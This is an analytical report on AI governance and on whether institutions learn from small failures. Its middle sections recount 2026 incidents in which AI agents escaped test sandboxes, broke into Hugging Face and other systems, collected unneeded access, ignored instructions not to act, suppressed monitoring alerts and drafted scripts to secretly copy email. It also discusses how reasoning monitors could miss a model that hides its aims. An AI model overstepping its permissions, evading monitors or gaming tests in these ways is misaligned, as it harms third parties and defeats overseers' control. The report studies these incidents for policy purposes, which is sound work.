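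On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and other reporters noted that it is voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended access to computer systems, have an internal team check the monitoring, engage an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for oversight. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's statement that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

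The accord is more specific about organisation than about safety. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both report passing an audit after quite different tests, and a company could look for a lenient auditor. California's process for validating auditors addresses this problem if it sets a high enough standard.

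On 3 December, officials and the six signatories agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. A first review four months after signing would make the accord much faster than any of the laws. No one knows yet how thorough the audits will be, and the accord sets no penalty for missing a date.

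The companies promised to meet regularly to set standards, but voluntary coordination could expose them to antitrust suits. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already brought such suits over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Unlike the accord, a statute could protect companies that agree on safety measures. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same measures as the accord.

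### What lasts and what has to change

These cases suggest which parts of an institution are likely to remain useful as AI becomes more capable.

| Feature | Does it carry over? | Evidence and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Yes | AISI's testers moved on to harder tests; the EU has few evaluators |
| Powers to demand information, inspect and fine | Yes | EU officials could ask about new problems at once; they still have to verify the answers |
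| Channels for reporting incidents | Mostly | A report can describe a failure that no legislator foresaw, if the developer notices it |
| Access to models before release | Yes, while it lasts | A developer can withdraw access that rests on an agreement |
| Risk categories based on intended use | Partly | They still fit a decision about a loan or a job, but a general-purpose model has no single use |
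| Fixed thresholds | No | The same amount of computing power yields different abilities in different years |
| Slow procedures | No | The EU's standards were late even for AI products known in 2021 |

The features of laws and institutions that last mostly concern who may ask for information, who must provide it and what happens if they don't. Those that fail tend to describe the technology or assume that it won't change before a committee finishes its work.

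Specific rules are still useful alongside broad powers. Developers can learn in advance from a fixed threshold whether they have duties, and job applicants can learn from a detailed category what rights they have. A regulator with only discretion could treat similar companies differently or avoid a politically difficult case. The EU's combination of a threshold, a power to change it and a power to designate individual models therefore seems sensible, even if the first threshold turns out to be wrong.

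Procedures are the hardest part to fix, because some of the delay they cause serves a purpose. Under Colorado's law, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation if it can be fixed. That is fair to a landlord who forgot to post a notice, but it would be far too long for a model that was copying itself to other computers. A law for advanced AI therefore needs a separate emergency procedure that lets officials act first and defend the decision in court afterwards.

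### The objection that rules for AGI are premature

Hatta (2025), in *Several Issues Regarding Data Governance in AGI*, argues that preparation for AGI can't wait, though he reports that some scholars think it is too early to regulate a technology that does not exist and may never. He defines AGI more narrowly than most writers do, as AI that can improve or replicate itself. Such a system might decide for itself which data to collect, so a person's consent to a company's plans would mean little. It might also change how it handles data each time it improved itself, so investigators could no longer trace where a result came from.

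Hatta adds that rules made early in AGI's development may quickly become obsolete, which partly supports the objection. If nobody knows how the system will work, a detailed rule about its data may be useless, and the Collingridge dilemma applies to the rule as well as to the technology. Hatta proposes adaptive governance, which combines continuous monitoring, rules that change with the system, and constraints built into the system itself. He offers no tested way to build in those constraints, and his list of problems comes from reasoning about hypothetical systems rather than from cases.

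On the day of the accord, a White House executive order directed officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and to prepare a legal definition of the new term within 60 days. The objectors' fear could come true if Congress attached duties to such a hurried definition. Companies and courts could spend years arguing over what counts as superintelligence while a dangerous system remained outside the definition.

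But legislators can prepare for AGI without defining it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes the possibility that a model could escape its developer's control and cause mass deaths or very large damage. Nearly everyone considers this a long-term issue, and the law addresses it through reports, published plans and whistleblower protection, none of which depends on whether the model is generally intelligent. The objection therefore counts strongly against detailed rules for a hypothetical machine but only weakly against powers, staff and reporting duties that officials can already use.

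Waiting also risks enforcement coming too late, as the European timetable illustrates. Parliament voted on foundation models in June 2023, and more than three years passed before the Commission could fine their developers, even though a bill was already under way. If a government began only after someone had demonstrated AGI and moved at the same speed, enforcement would begin more than three years later. That might be soon enough in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one officials would have to use whatever powers they already had.

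## Whether societies learn from smaller failures

A slow takeoff would give governments and companies years to watch weaker AI systems fail and prepare for stronger ones, but they might not use that time. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna (2020) looked for evidence of how they might respond in the covid-19 pandemic, which was then a few months old. She used Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output would grow about 19% a year over those four years, so AI would have transformed the economy well before growth peaked.

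### Three advantages that governments wasted in 2020

People usually consider a slow takeoff safer because institutions can learn from experience, act on warning signs, and agree in time that there is a serious problem. Krakovna argued that the pandemic offered all these advantages and that most of the world's institutions failed to use them.

Health officials had learned useful lessons from earlier epidemics such as SARS, which another coronavirus caused in 2003. They did not manage to generalise those lessons to covid-19, which behaved differently. For example, people without symptoms could pass it on, which makes finding and isolating the sick much less effective. Krakovna worried that general AI might differ from earlier AI in some comparable way, so that remedies for the earlier systems would no longer work.

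Experts had predicted a coronavirus outbreak for years, and Western countries had at least a month's notice while the virus spread in China. Most still did not stock up on protective equipment or expand testing capacity, though these precautions were cheap and the danger was easy to picture. Krakovna thought this was a bad sign for AI, whose risks are less tangible.

In March 2020, many people were still dismissing COVID-19 as no worse than flu, so anyone who wanted to act in time had to act before most others agreed and risk looking hysterical. Krakovna expected the same with AI, because people can respond to each advance by deciding that it isn't real AI. If household robots never try to take over the world, people may even count that as evidence that the worries are overblown.

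She concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions became more competent first. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* finds that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall, but that it isn't unambiguously safer, because powerful AI would already have disrupted society before the greatest dangers appeared.

Some readers objected that covid-19 had raised many new problems at once. Hardly any American official had ever ordered a whole population to stay at home, and a country short of masks could not simply buy them from a country without an epidemic. The effects of misaligned AI may also change greatly as systems become more capable, but its causes may not, and researchers can study them in advance. A slow takeoff would also leave more time to respond. Most governments took about two months to act on covid-19, which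 was too slow for a virus but would be quick for a process lasting several years.

The point about new problems is the weaker part of this objection. Anyone planning for a respiratory pandemic could have foreseen a shortage of masks, and governments also mishandled problems they already understood, as the main objector came to accept. The point about time is stronger, but governments acted within two months partly because hospitals were filling up, and a slow takeoff may never produce a week in which everyone can see that action is urgent.

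Another objection was that the pandemic resembled a fast takeoff, because the virus appeared suddenly. That comparison fits the response during 2020, which is a test of how governments would cope with a takeoff lasting months. But their readiness before 2020 shows how they use a long period of warning. They had about seventeen years to prepare after SARS, so a lack of time can't explain why they were unprepared.

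Institutions did improve somewhat with practice. Governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than they had to the original virus, though their responses were still flawed. In a later review comment under Krakovna's post, the reviewer recalled that Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid cancelling Christmas, and that several countries banned travel because of Omicron when it was already spreading inside their borders. The reviewer took the faster reaction to Omicron as a sign that disasters with narrow AI could teach institutions to respond to warnings, "at least warning signs that are similar to those they have encountered before". The signs may not be similar if advanced AI fails in new ways.

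### Focusing events and near misses

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible disaster that draws attention to a neglected problem. The attention usually fades, so people who already have a proposal are the most likely to benefit. A ministry with a finished draft on reporting AI incidents might get it through parliament within months of an accident, while a ministry without a draft would spend those months writing one. The policies adopted may therefore depend more on which plans were ready than on what caused the accident.

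Most failures are not disasters, though. A near miss is a failure that could easily have caused serious harm but didn't. People can learn from a near miss to be more careful, or they can become less careful if they take the harmless outcome as proof that their safeguards work.

Suppose, for example, that each time an AI agent escapes from a test environment, there is a 10% chance that it does serious damage. The chance that five escapes in a row do no serious damage is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so most laboratories that had five escapes would have no serious damage to report. A manager who counted only damage would feel safer after each escape, even though each one was a reason to stop.

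Small failures are thus most likely to change policy when they hurt someone publicly, and least likely when nobody is harmed. Relying on them is risky because the most useful accident would be bad enough to get a government's attention but not bad enough to do lasting damage, and nobody can ensure that such an accident happens before a worse one.

### The Hugging Face breach

In 2026, AI agents caused a series of incidents that are a better test of whether societies learn from smaller failures than an analogy with a virus. In the most serious, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates of the events that preceded it.

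On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a shared software service, although they were supposed to work separately. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet from an environment meant to prevent this. An internal team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. By 4 July, the agents were using the service so heavily that it stopped working. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which also happened to erase the agents' messages. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.

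By 8 July, the agents were online again and had a new message board. They compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July while looking for solutions to the test they were taking. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, and by then agents had also gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed its role in them the next day.

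The direct damage was limited. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test, and had not affected other customers' models or data.

OpenAI's handling of the July outage is a good example of a near miss that people mistook for a success. The problem seemed solved once the service worked again, but the people who dealt with the outage did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. More than six weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the attack on Hugging Face, and all the information needed for a warning was inside one company. Krakovna was writing about governments, but a company with strong reasons to watch its own systems made a similar mistake within weeks.

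### Other agents that acted without permission

Several other developers had incidents of their own, and OpenAI had more than one. Anthropic disclosed four between July and September, the last of them reported in Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* summarises them. In each case, the company was evaluating a model's hacking skills in an environment that someone had connected to the internet by mistake:

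- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered another organisation's system and read a user's personal information, after its attempts to abort had failed.
- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model compromised accounts that had nothing to do with the test before it backed off.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that real computers installed.

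Some of the testing environments came from contractors. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) reports that some of the simulated networks the firm Irregular builds for testing models from several leading developers were connected to the real internet.

These were all hacking exercises, but Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes a New York Times report of at least four more incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to hack government and university websites without instructions to do so. In the May case, the task was to retrieve data. California's attorney general also alleges that OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). An agent that tries to get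 around access restrictions can therefore cause an incident in ordinary office work, even if no one asks it to hack.

In late November the reports were about consumer products. *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, cites Reuters as reporting that more than 24 internal posts at Meta described unprompted actions by the company's agent, Muse. One employee discovered that Muse had read a private message on the encrypted service Signal when it reminded them to reply. Meta called these isolated incidents. The security firm NewCore counted 31 attempts in five days by two of xAI's agents to get into its employees' accounts, some of them after an owner had told the agent four times not to act on its own. NewCore sells protection against such agents, so it has an interest in the finding. The article also mentions an unsanctioned attempt to hack a non-profit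 with Google's Gemini agents, but gives no details.

It is hard to say how common this behaviour is. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340 in all. The previous peak, in March, was 10.5 a day, according to the Hindustan Times. Part of the rise may be due to wider use of agents and more journalists looking for such stories. Even so, institutions had many incidents to learn from during the year.

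### Repairs, pauses and the escape of 20 September

OpenAI first responded to the breach by bringing in outsiders. In updates to its original announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the security company CrowdStrike was checking its account of the attack, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, were assessing the models' behaviour. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused some of its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. On 26 August, OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot" and announced better-isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and much more computing power for monitoring. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

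On 20 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI's announcement, another research model got out of its environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, which IBTimes UK summarises, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but no automatic mechanism stopped the run, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened.

OpenAI had learned something since July, when the alarm came eight days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face. In September it came within minutes. But OpenAI had improved its detection of escapes more than its ability to stop them. The September incident exposed this weakness, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company improved its shutdown systems as well as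 its monitoring before resuming on 1 October. So OpenAI repaired the weakness that each incident exposed. This is progress, but health officials learned from SARS in the same way.

During the pause, OpenAI also had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and some reached the live internet. The company reported that none of the routes was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. An exercise like this avoids the problem with near misses, because the people running it treat every escape as a failure, even if it does no damage.

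The table separates responses that altered what someone did from those that so far amount to statements or demands.

| Response | Date in 2026 | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first repair | July | Removed one known weakness; the agents were online again by 8 July |
| OpenAI's first training pause and new safeguards | August | Faster detection, but the run of 20 September did not stop automatically |
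| Anthropic's halt to outside cybersecurity evaluations | August | Stopped the activity in which its incidents had occurred, for a time |
| OpenAI's second pause | 20 September to 1 October | Barred internet access and improved shutdown systems |
| OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Kept one model from the public |
| Declaration by the leaders of Finland and Norway | September | Nothing directly; it calls for compulsory testing before release |
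| California's subpoena and lawsuit | October and November | OpenAI has to answer in court; no ruling yet |

The pauses were costly enough to show that OpenAI took the incidents seriously. An 11-day pause was long enough to correct settings, patch software and run an exercise, but not to solve a difficult research problem. The cancelled release may have cost more, because paying customers did not get the product.

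Some statements came from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly about AI. The Hindustan Times reports that his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research there, agreed and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Such statements may influence officials or colleagues later, but they don't change how anyone trains a model.

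Not every sensible rule from 2026 was a response to these failures. The Reserve Bank of India published draft guidance on 24 June, before the Hugging Face breach, that would require banks to be able to override or switch off their models. Several American banks have since reportedly begun to limit what their own agents can access. Signal blocked screenshots of its app so that built-in agents could not use them to read private messages, though its president admitted that agents might still read them in other ways. The American banks and Signal stood to lose money or customers, and they changed their practices without waiting for a law.

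### What followed from October to December

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training at the beginning of the month. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had reported weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Outsiders therefore knew more than they had in the spring, when only the company knew of the early signs, but they still had to rely on OpenAI's own account of the repairs.

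California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Bonta relied on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which is specific to AI. This fits both the pattern that broad powers remain useful longest and the idea of a focusing event, since those laws were ready for use.

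According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but told investigators about more than 80. Most of these were presumably near misses rather than successful attacks, and near misses are the failures outsiders are least likely to hear about. A society can't learn from incidents that a company keeps to itself, and in this case the company disclosed the larger number only under a subpoena or something close to one.

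OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. The complaint has some merit, since a company that publishes little would give prosecutors less to quote. If developers conclude that openness leads to lawsuits, they may disclose fewer near misses. Legal protection for reports made promptly would reduce that risk, though it should not cover the harm itself.

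The fines would do little to deter OpenAI. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both OpenAI defendants, the total would be $400,000, though it might count violations differently. An order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter far more. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

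The European Commission questioned developers in November, and on 3 December, nearly five months after the breach, the signatories of the White House accord agreed on deadlines. Governments had done much more than after most earlier warnings about AI, but the main results were questions, a lawsuit and voluntary promises.

### Disagreement about what had happened

Krakovna was too pessimistic in one respect. She expected people to dismiss AI risk until general AI arrived, but in 2026 the developer itself described its failure as a warning. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes an interview in which Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented". Officials, journalists and rival companies all accepted that agents had broken into another company on their own.

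SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports a split over whether OpenAI's announcement was a confession or an advertisement for how powerful its models were. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander writes that people played down the breach by saying that OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test, that it might have set up the environment badly, and that models had been cheating on tests for years. Alexander thinks these points miss what matters, which is that a misaligned AI system went out of control.

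In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he also recalls that sceptics used to argue differently. Some granted that AI might be dangerous if someone could "magically" obtain billions of dollars' worth of computing power and make it a thousand times larger. Companies then did such things by ordinary means. This resembles the goalpost-moving that Krakovna described, except that people now do it after incidents as well as advances.

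OpenAI changed its mind about the main lesson of the breach. It writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the breach mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, and that a break-in was only one form such behaviour could take. Bonta instead blamed a company culture that put growth before safety, and dismissed "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI.

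These explanations are compatible, since a company in a hurry can train a misaligned model and also test it in a poorly secured environment. But they point to different remedies. People who see a security problem will want stronger safeguards, while those who see a cultural problem will want penalties and inspections. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that better safeguards won't be enough if models keep improving. He says developers have to change the training that produces this behaviour, but nobody knows how. In a later article, *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, he also blames a "colossal failure of supervision", so he would include the other remedies too.

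The most obvious danger is that institutions adopt the easiest remedy and consider the problem solved. Stronger containment is the easiest, and it also appeals to companies because they can show it to regulators. Penalties may stay effective longest, because a company with more to lose from an escape has a reason to take precautions that no official has thought of.

### Whether these failures resemble the ones people fear

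The policy researcher Justin Bullock, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the breach one of the first real examples of the loss of control that safety researchers have long feared. Stuart Russell took a similar view in November and pointed out that the agents had returned from Hugging Face to take over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

The agents' behaviour was a milder form of what Bostrom and others had predicted of much more capable systems, predictions that many researchers had considered fanciful. The agents divided work among themselves and collected access that their own tasks didn't need but that might be useful to the group later. At least one recognised that attacking another company might be outside its instructions and continued anyway.

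The agents' motive was much more ordinary than in Bostrom's scenario. They were trying to pass a test, and some continued for days after finding the answer, on the mistaken assumption that the grader would also check how they had found it. Nothing suggests that they had lasting aims or were waiting until people could no longer stop them. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Letting a model report that it can't find a solution, and rewarding it when this is true, might therefore have prevented much of the trouble, though it would do little about a system with plans of its own.

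Like SARS patients, the July agents had visible symptoms, because they wrote down what they were doing and sometimes that they probably should not be doing it. OpenAI responded by putting far more computing power into monitoring this written reasoning, which should work for as long as models continue to reveal their intentions in it. A system that concealed its aims would be more like an infected person without symptoms, and an institution that had become very good at monitoring written reasoning might be slow to notice it.

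Later disclosures came closer to this problem. In early October OpenAI reported that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts from the monitoring system and to disable monitoring. A month later it published research that found more capable models harder to supervise. Bonta cites both in his complaint. On 18 November the company disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised person, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in text an agent will read. If so, training meant to prevent one failure may have contributed to another.

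How much people can learn from any of these incidents depends on how broadly they describe it. OpenAI compares the July agents to a program from about ten years ago that played a boat-racing game and went round collecting targets instead of finishing the race. It would have helped to learn from that program that a system that can't get its reward legitimately will try whatever else it can reach, so its developers should assume that it can reach more than they intended. Someone at OpenAI who had applied this lesson to the reports from late May could have known that the evaluations should stop without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. A lesson limited to the boat-racing game would have been useless within a year, and the lesson that AI sometimes does things people don't want is too vague to act on.

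## What the division costs research and policy

OpenAI missed a warning in July 2026 partly because one team did not know what another had seen in May. Many researchers think the division between near-term and long-term work does similar damage on a larger scale. They say the two groups misunderstand each other and neglect questions that neither considers its own. Some add that talk of distant dangers draws attention and money away from present harms. Others add that governments listen less to a field whose researchers argue with each other.

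### Etzioni's survey and Bostrom's argument

In 2016 Oren Etzioni tried to show that experts did not share Nick Bostrom's worry about superintelligence. He asked AI researchers only when they thought it would arrive, and 80 of them (41%) answered. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, nobody expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never arrive. Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity.

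Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the answers did not support this conclusion. Russell had taken part in the survey and chosen "more than 25 years". Bostrom had written that experts' usual forecasts gave too little probability to late dates. Etzioni's reasoning would imply that neither man thought superintelligent AI was a threat. Bostrom's own survey had asked about the danger, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or very badly for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that anyone who ignores catastrophes more than 25 years away would have to ignore climate change too.

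Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not defend the argument that advanced AI poses no danger because it will arrive late. The two sides had thus spent a public exchange on forecasts that hardly differed.

One exchange doesn't show that such misreadings are common, but a later misreading has lasted longer. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that AI replacing people as the leading intelligence was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, though he added that those problems were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two critics of AI safety research, left out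 the last 14 words of Hinton's sentence when they quoted it. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) leaves out the same words. Without them, Hinton seems to dismiss bias and discrimination, although he wanted action on them as well.

### Questions that fall between the fields

Researchers often call the two groups AI safety and AI ethics, though the names don't match long-term and near-term work exactly. Silva and Oduro had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They counted a paper as safety if it was mainly about misalignment, misuse or loss of control of highly capable systems, and as ethics if it was mainly about harm that AI does to people and groups.

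Some of the ethics papers reported that safety methods harmed users from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. The methods were filters for toxic language and, in one case, alignment training. A filter might, for example, mistake ordinary dialect for abuse. The people who build the filters are best placed to correct this, but only 8 of the 2,182 safety abstracts mention race. A safety researcher who read only safety papers would probably never learn of the problem.

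Part of this gap exists because Silva and Oduro told the models to put most work on social bias under ethics. They therefore also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their label, and found only three that described racial harm in the language of safety.

It is harder to show that the division leads researchers to neglect the middle range, where AI does more than fill existing human roles. A study of what happens when one recruitment program screens applicants for most large employers might come under environmental and societal impact, which has 33 papers, or under safety policy, strategy and forecasting, which have 27 together, compared with 949 for privacy and 761 for interpretability. But these counts come from mostly technical conferences, and a lawyer or economist who studied the program would probably publish elsewhere. As Parson pointed out, the middle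 range is also difficult to study for reasons unrelated to rival communities.

Near-term and long-term AI researchers both lose if they neglect the concerns they share. In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas note that effects such as surveillance and job automation may become more disruptive as AI improves, and that some long-term researchers think systems well below human level could pose catastrophic risks.

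### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used lists of authors to measure how separate the two fields are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442. About 45% of these matched only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms and 9.5% both.

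Roytburg and Miller then linked every pair of authors who had written a paper together. After they excluded people with only one paper, 4,564 authors remained, and 83.1% of the links joined two people from the same field. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% joined two safety authors, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. These figures imply that of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 cross between the fields. If the same authors had chosen their partners without regard to field, only about 51 links in 100 would have stayed within one field, so the preference for one's own field is fairly strong.

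The fields are less separate than the main figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaboration between authors who focus exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but 51% of the authors in the network had matched terms from both lists. Co-authors share their paper's classification, so someone with only safety papers can't have written one with someone who has only ethics papers. The links between the fields must therefore involve authors with mixed records, whom the calculation presumably assigned to whichever field they leaned towards.

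Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of these chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Well-connected authors link almost any two groups in such a network, so this result is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular. Another test gives better evidence that the fields are separate. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of the pairs from different fields, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

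People can also learn from papers they did not help to write, and Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured collaboration rather than the exchange of ideas. They did not compare the quality of joint and separate work either. The toxic-language filters are better evidence that the division does harm, because in that case one group found a fault in the other's methods.

### The charge of distraction

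In her 2016 New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Kate Crawford complained that warnings by Elon Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences while software was already making discrimination worse. In *Nature* the same year, she and Calo argued that fears about the future were also distracting researchers from the risks of systems in use.

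In 2023, *Nature*'s editors called for people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in Price, 2023, *Big Bang, Low Bar*). They added that the image of an all-powerful machine benefits technology companies because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation.

These complaints concern several resources, and long-term work might use up one without affecting another. *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (Krakovna, 2018) therefore considers them one at a time.

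She largely agreed with the critics about media attention. Most articles about advanced AI were alarmist and reminded her of the *Terminator* films, and she would have been happy for journalists to drop superintelligence and write about existing systems. She saw little competition for money, because donors such as Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project gave to long-term safety out of a particular interest in it and would probably not have funded work unrelated to advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute's first grants had even supported some research on current economic and legal problems. She also thought that long-term work had drawn away very few researchers. The field was tiny and attracted different people, since someone who cares most about social justice is more likely to choose to work on algorithmic bias.

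Her argument about money applies better to private donors than to governments. When Britain told its AI institute in 2025 to leave bias to others, it was deciding how one public body would use its staff and budget. The long-term field is also no longer tiny. Silva and Oduro counted 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

While safety's share of papers grew, ethics research rose from 318 papers to 1,213 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. Safety therefore gained share mostly from the rest of machine learning. This is evidence against Crawford and Calo's claim about researchers, but it is not conclusive, because ethics research might have grown faster without competition from safety. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, the ethics share fell to 4.2%.

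Häggström explains how attention to one field could help the other. Suppose the public gives 100 units of attention to the effects of AI, 80 to ethics and 20 to safety. If the total is fixed and safety's share rises to 40, ethics drops to 60. But if warnings about extinction make people more interested in AI as a whole, the total might rise to 130, and ethics would then have 90 even with safety at 40.

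Häggström cites two early studies that point towards the second case, though he considers neither conclusive. Erich Grunewald looked at various signs of attention and funding after the open letters about extreme AI risk in spring 2023, and found that AI ethics gained substantially during the rest of that year. The release of GPT-4 at about the same time might account for some of this. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first encountered AI safety concerns were more willing to support action on ethical problems.

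When he began his essay, Häggström expected each group to accuse the other of taking attention away. He found that demands for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He says his own sympathies are mostly with AI safety, and he did not count the demands systematically. People can also belittle a problem without asking anyone to stop discussing it. For example, Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter".

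### Price's answer to *Nature*

Huw Price, a philosopher who formerly directed academic work at CSER, bases his reply on the risk-management rule that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

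Price suggests a much lower limit for a technology that might kill everyone. He takes commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper bound on the acceptable risk. Dismissing existential risk from AI would therefore require extremely strong evidence that it is negligible. Price argues that *Nature*'s editors could not have had such evidence, and calls their dismissiveness "little short of reckless".

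One objection is that this rule would let anyone stop any project by imagining a large enough disaster. Price accepts that such cases also require expert judgement. He replies that leading scientists have raised the concern about AI, and that the probabilities they give are far from tiny.

This is a good answer to the view that existential risk does not deserve serious discussion. It does not answer Crawford's complaint about resources, because a risk can deserve study and still take up too much of journalists' or officials' time. Price knows that time and money are limited, and wants a single community that considers both kinds of risk together when it allocates them.

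### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in all. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part more than once, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

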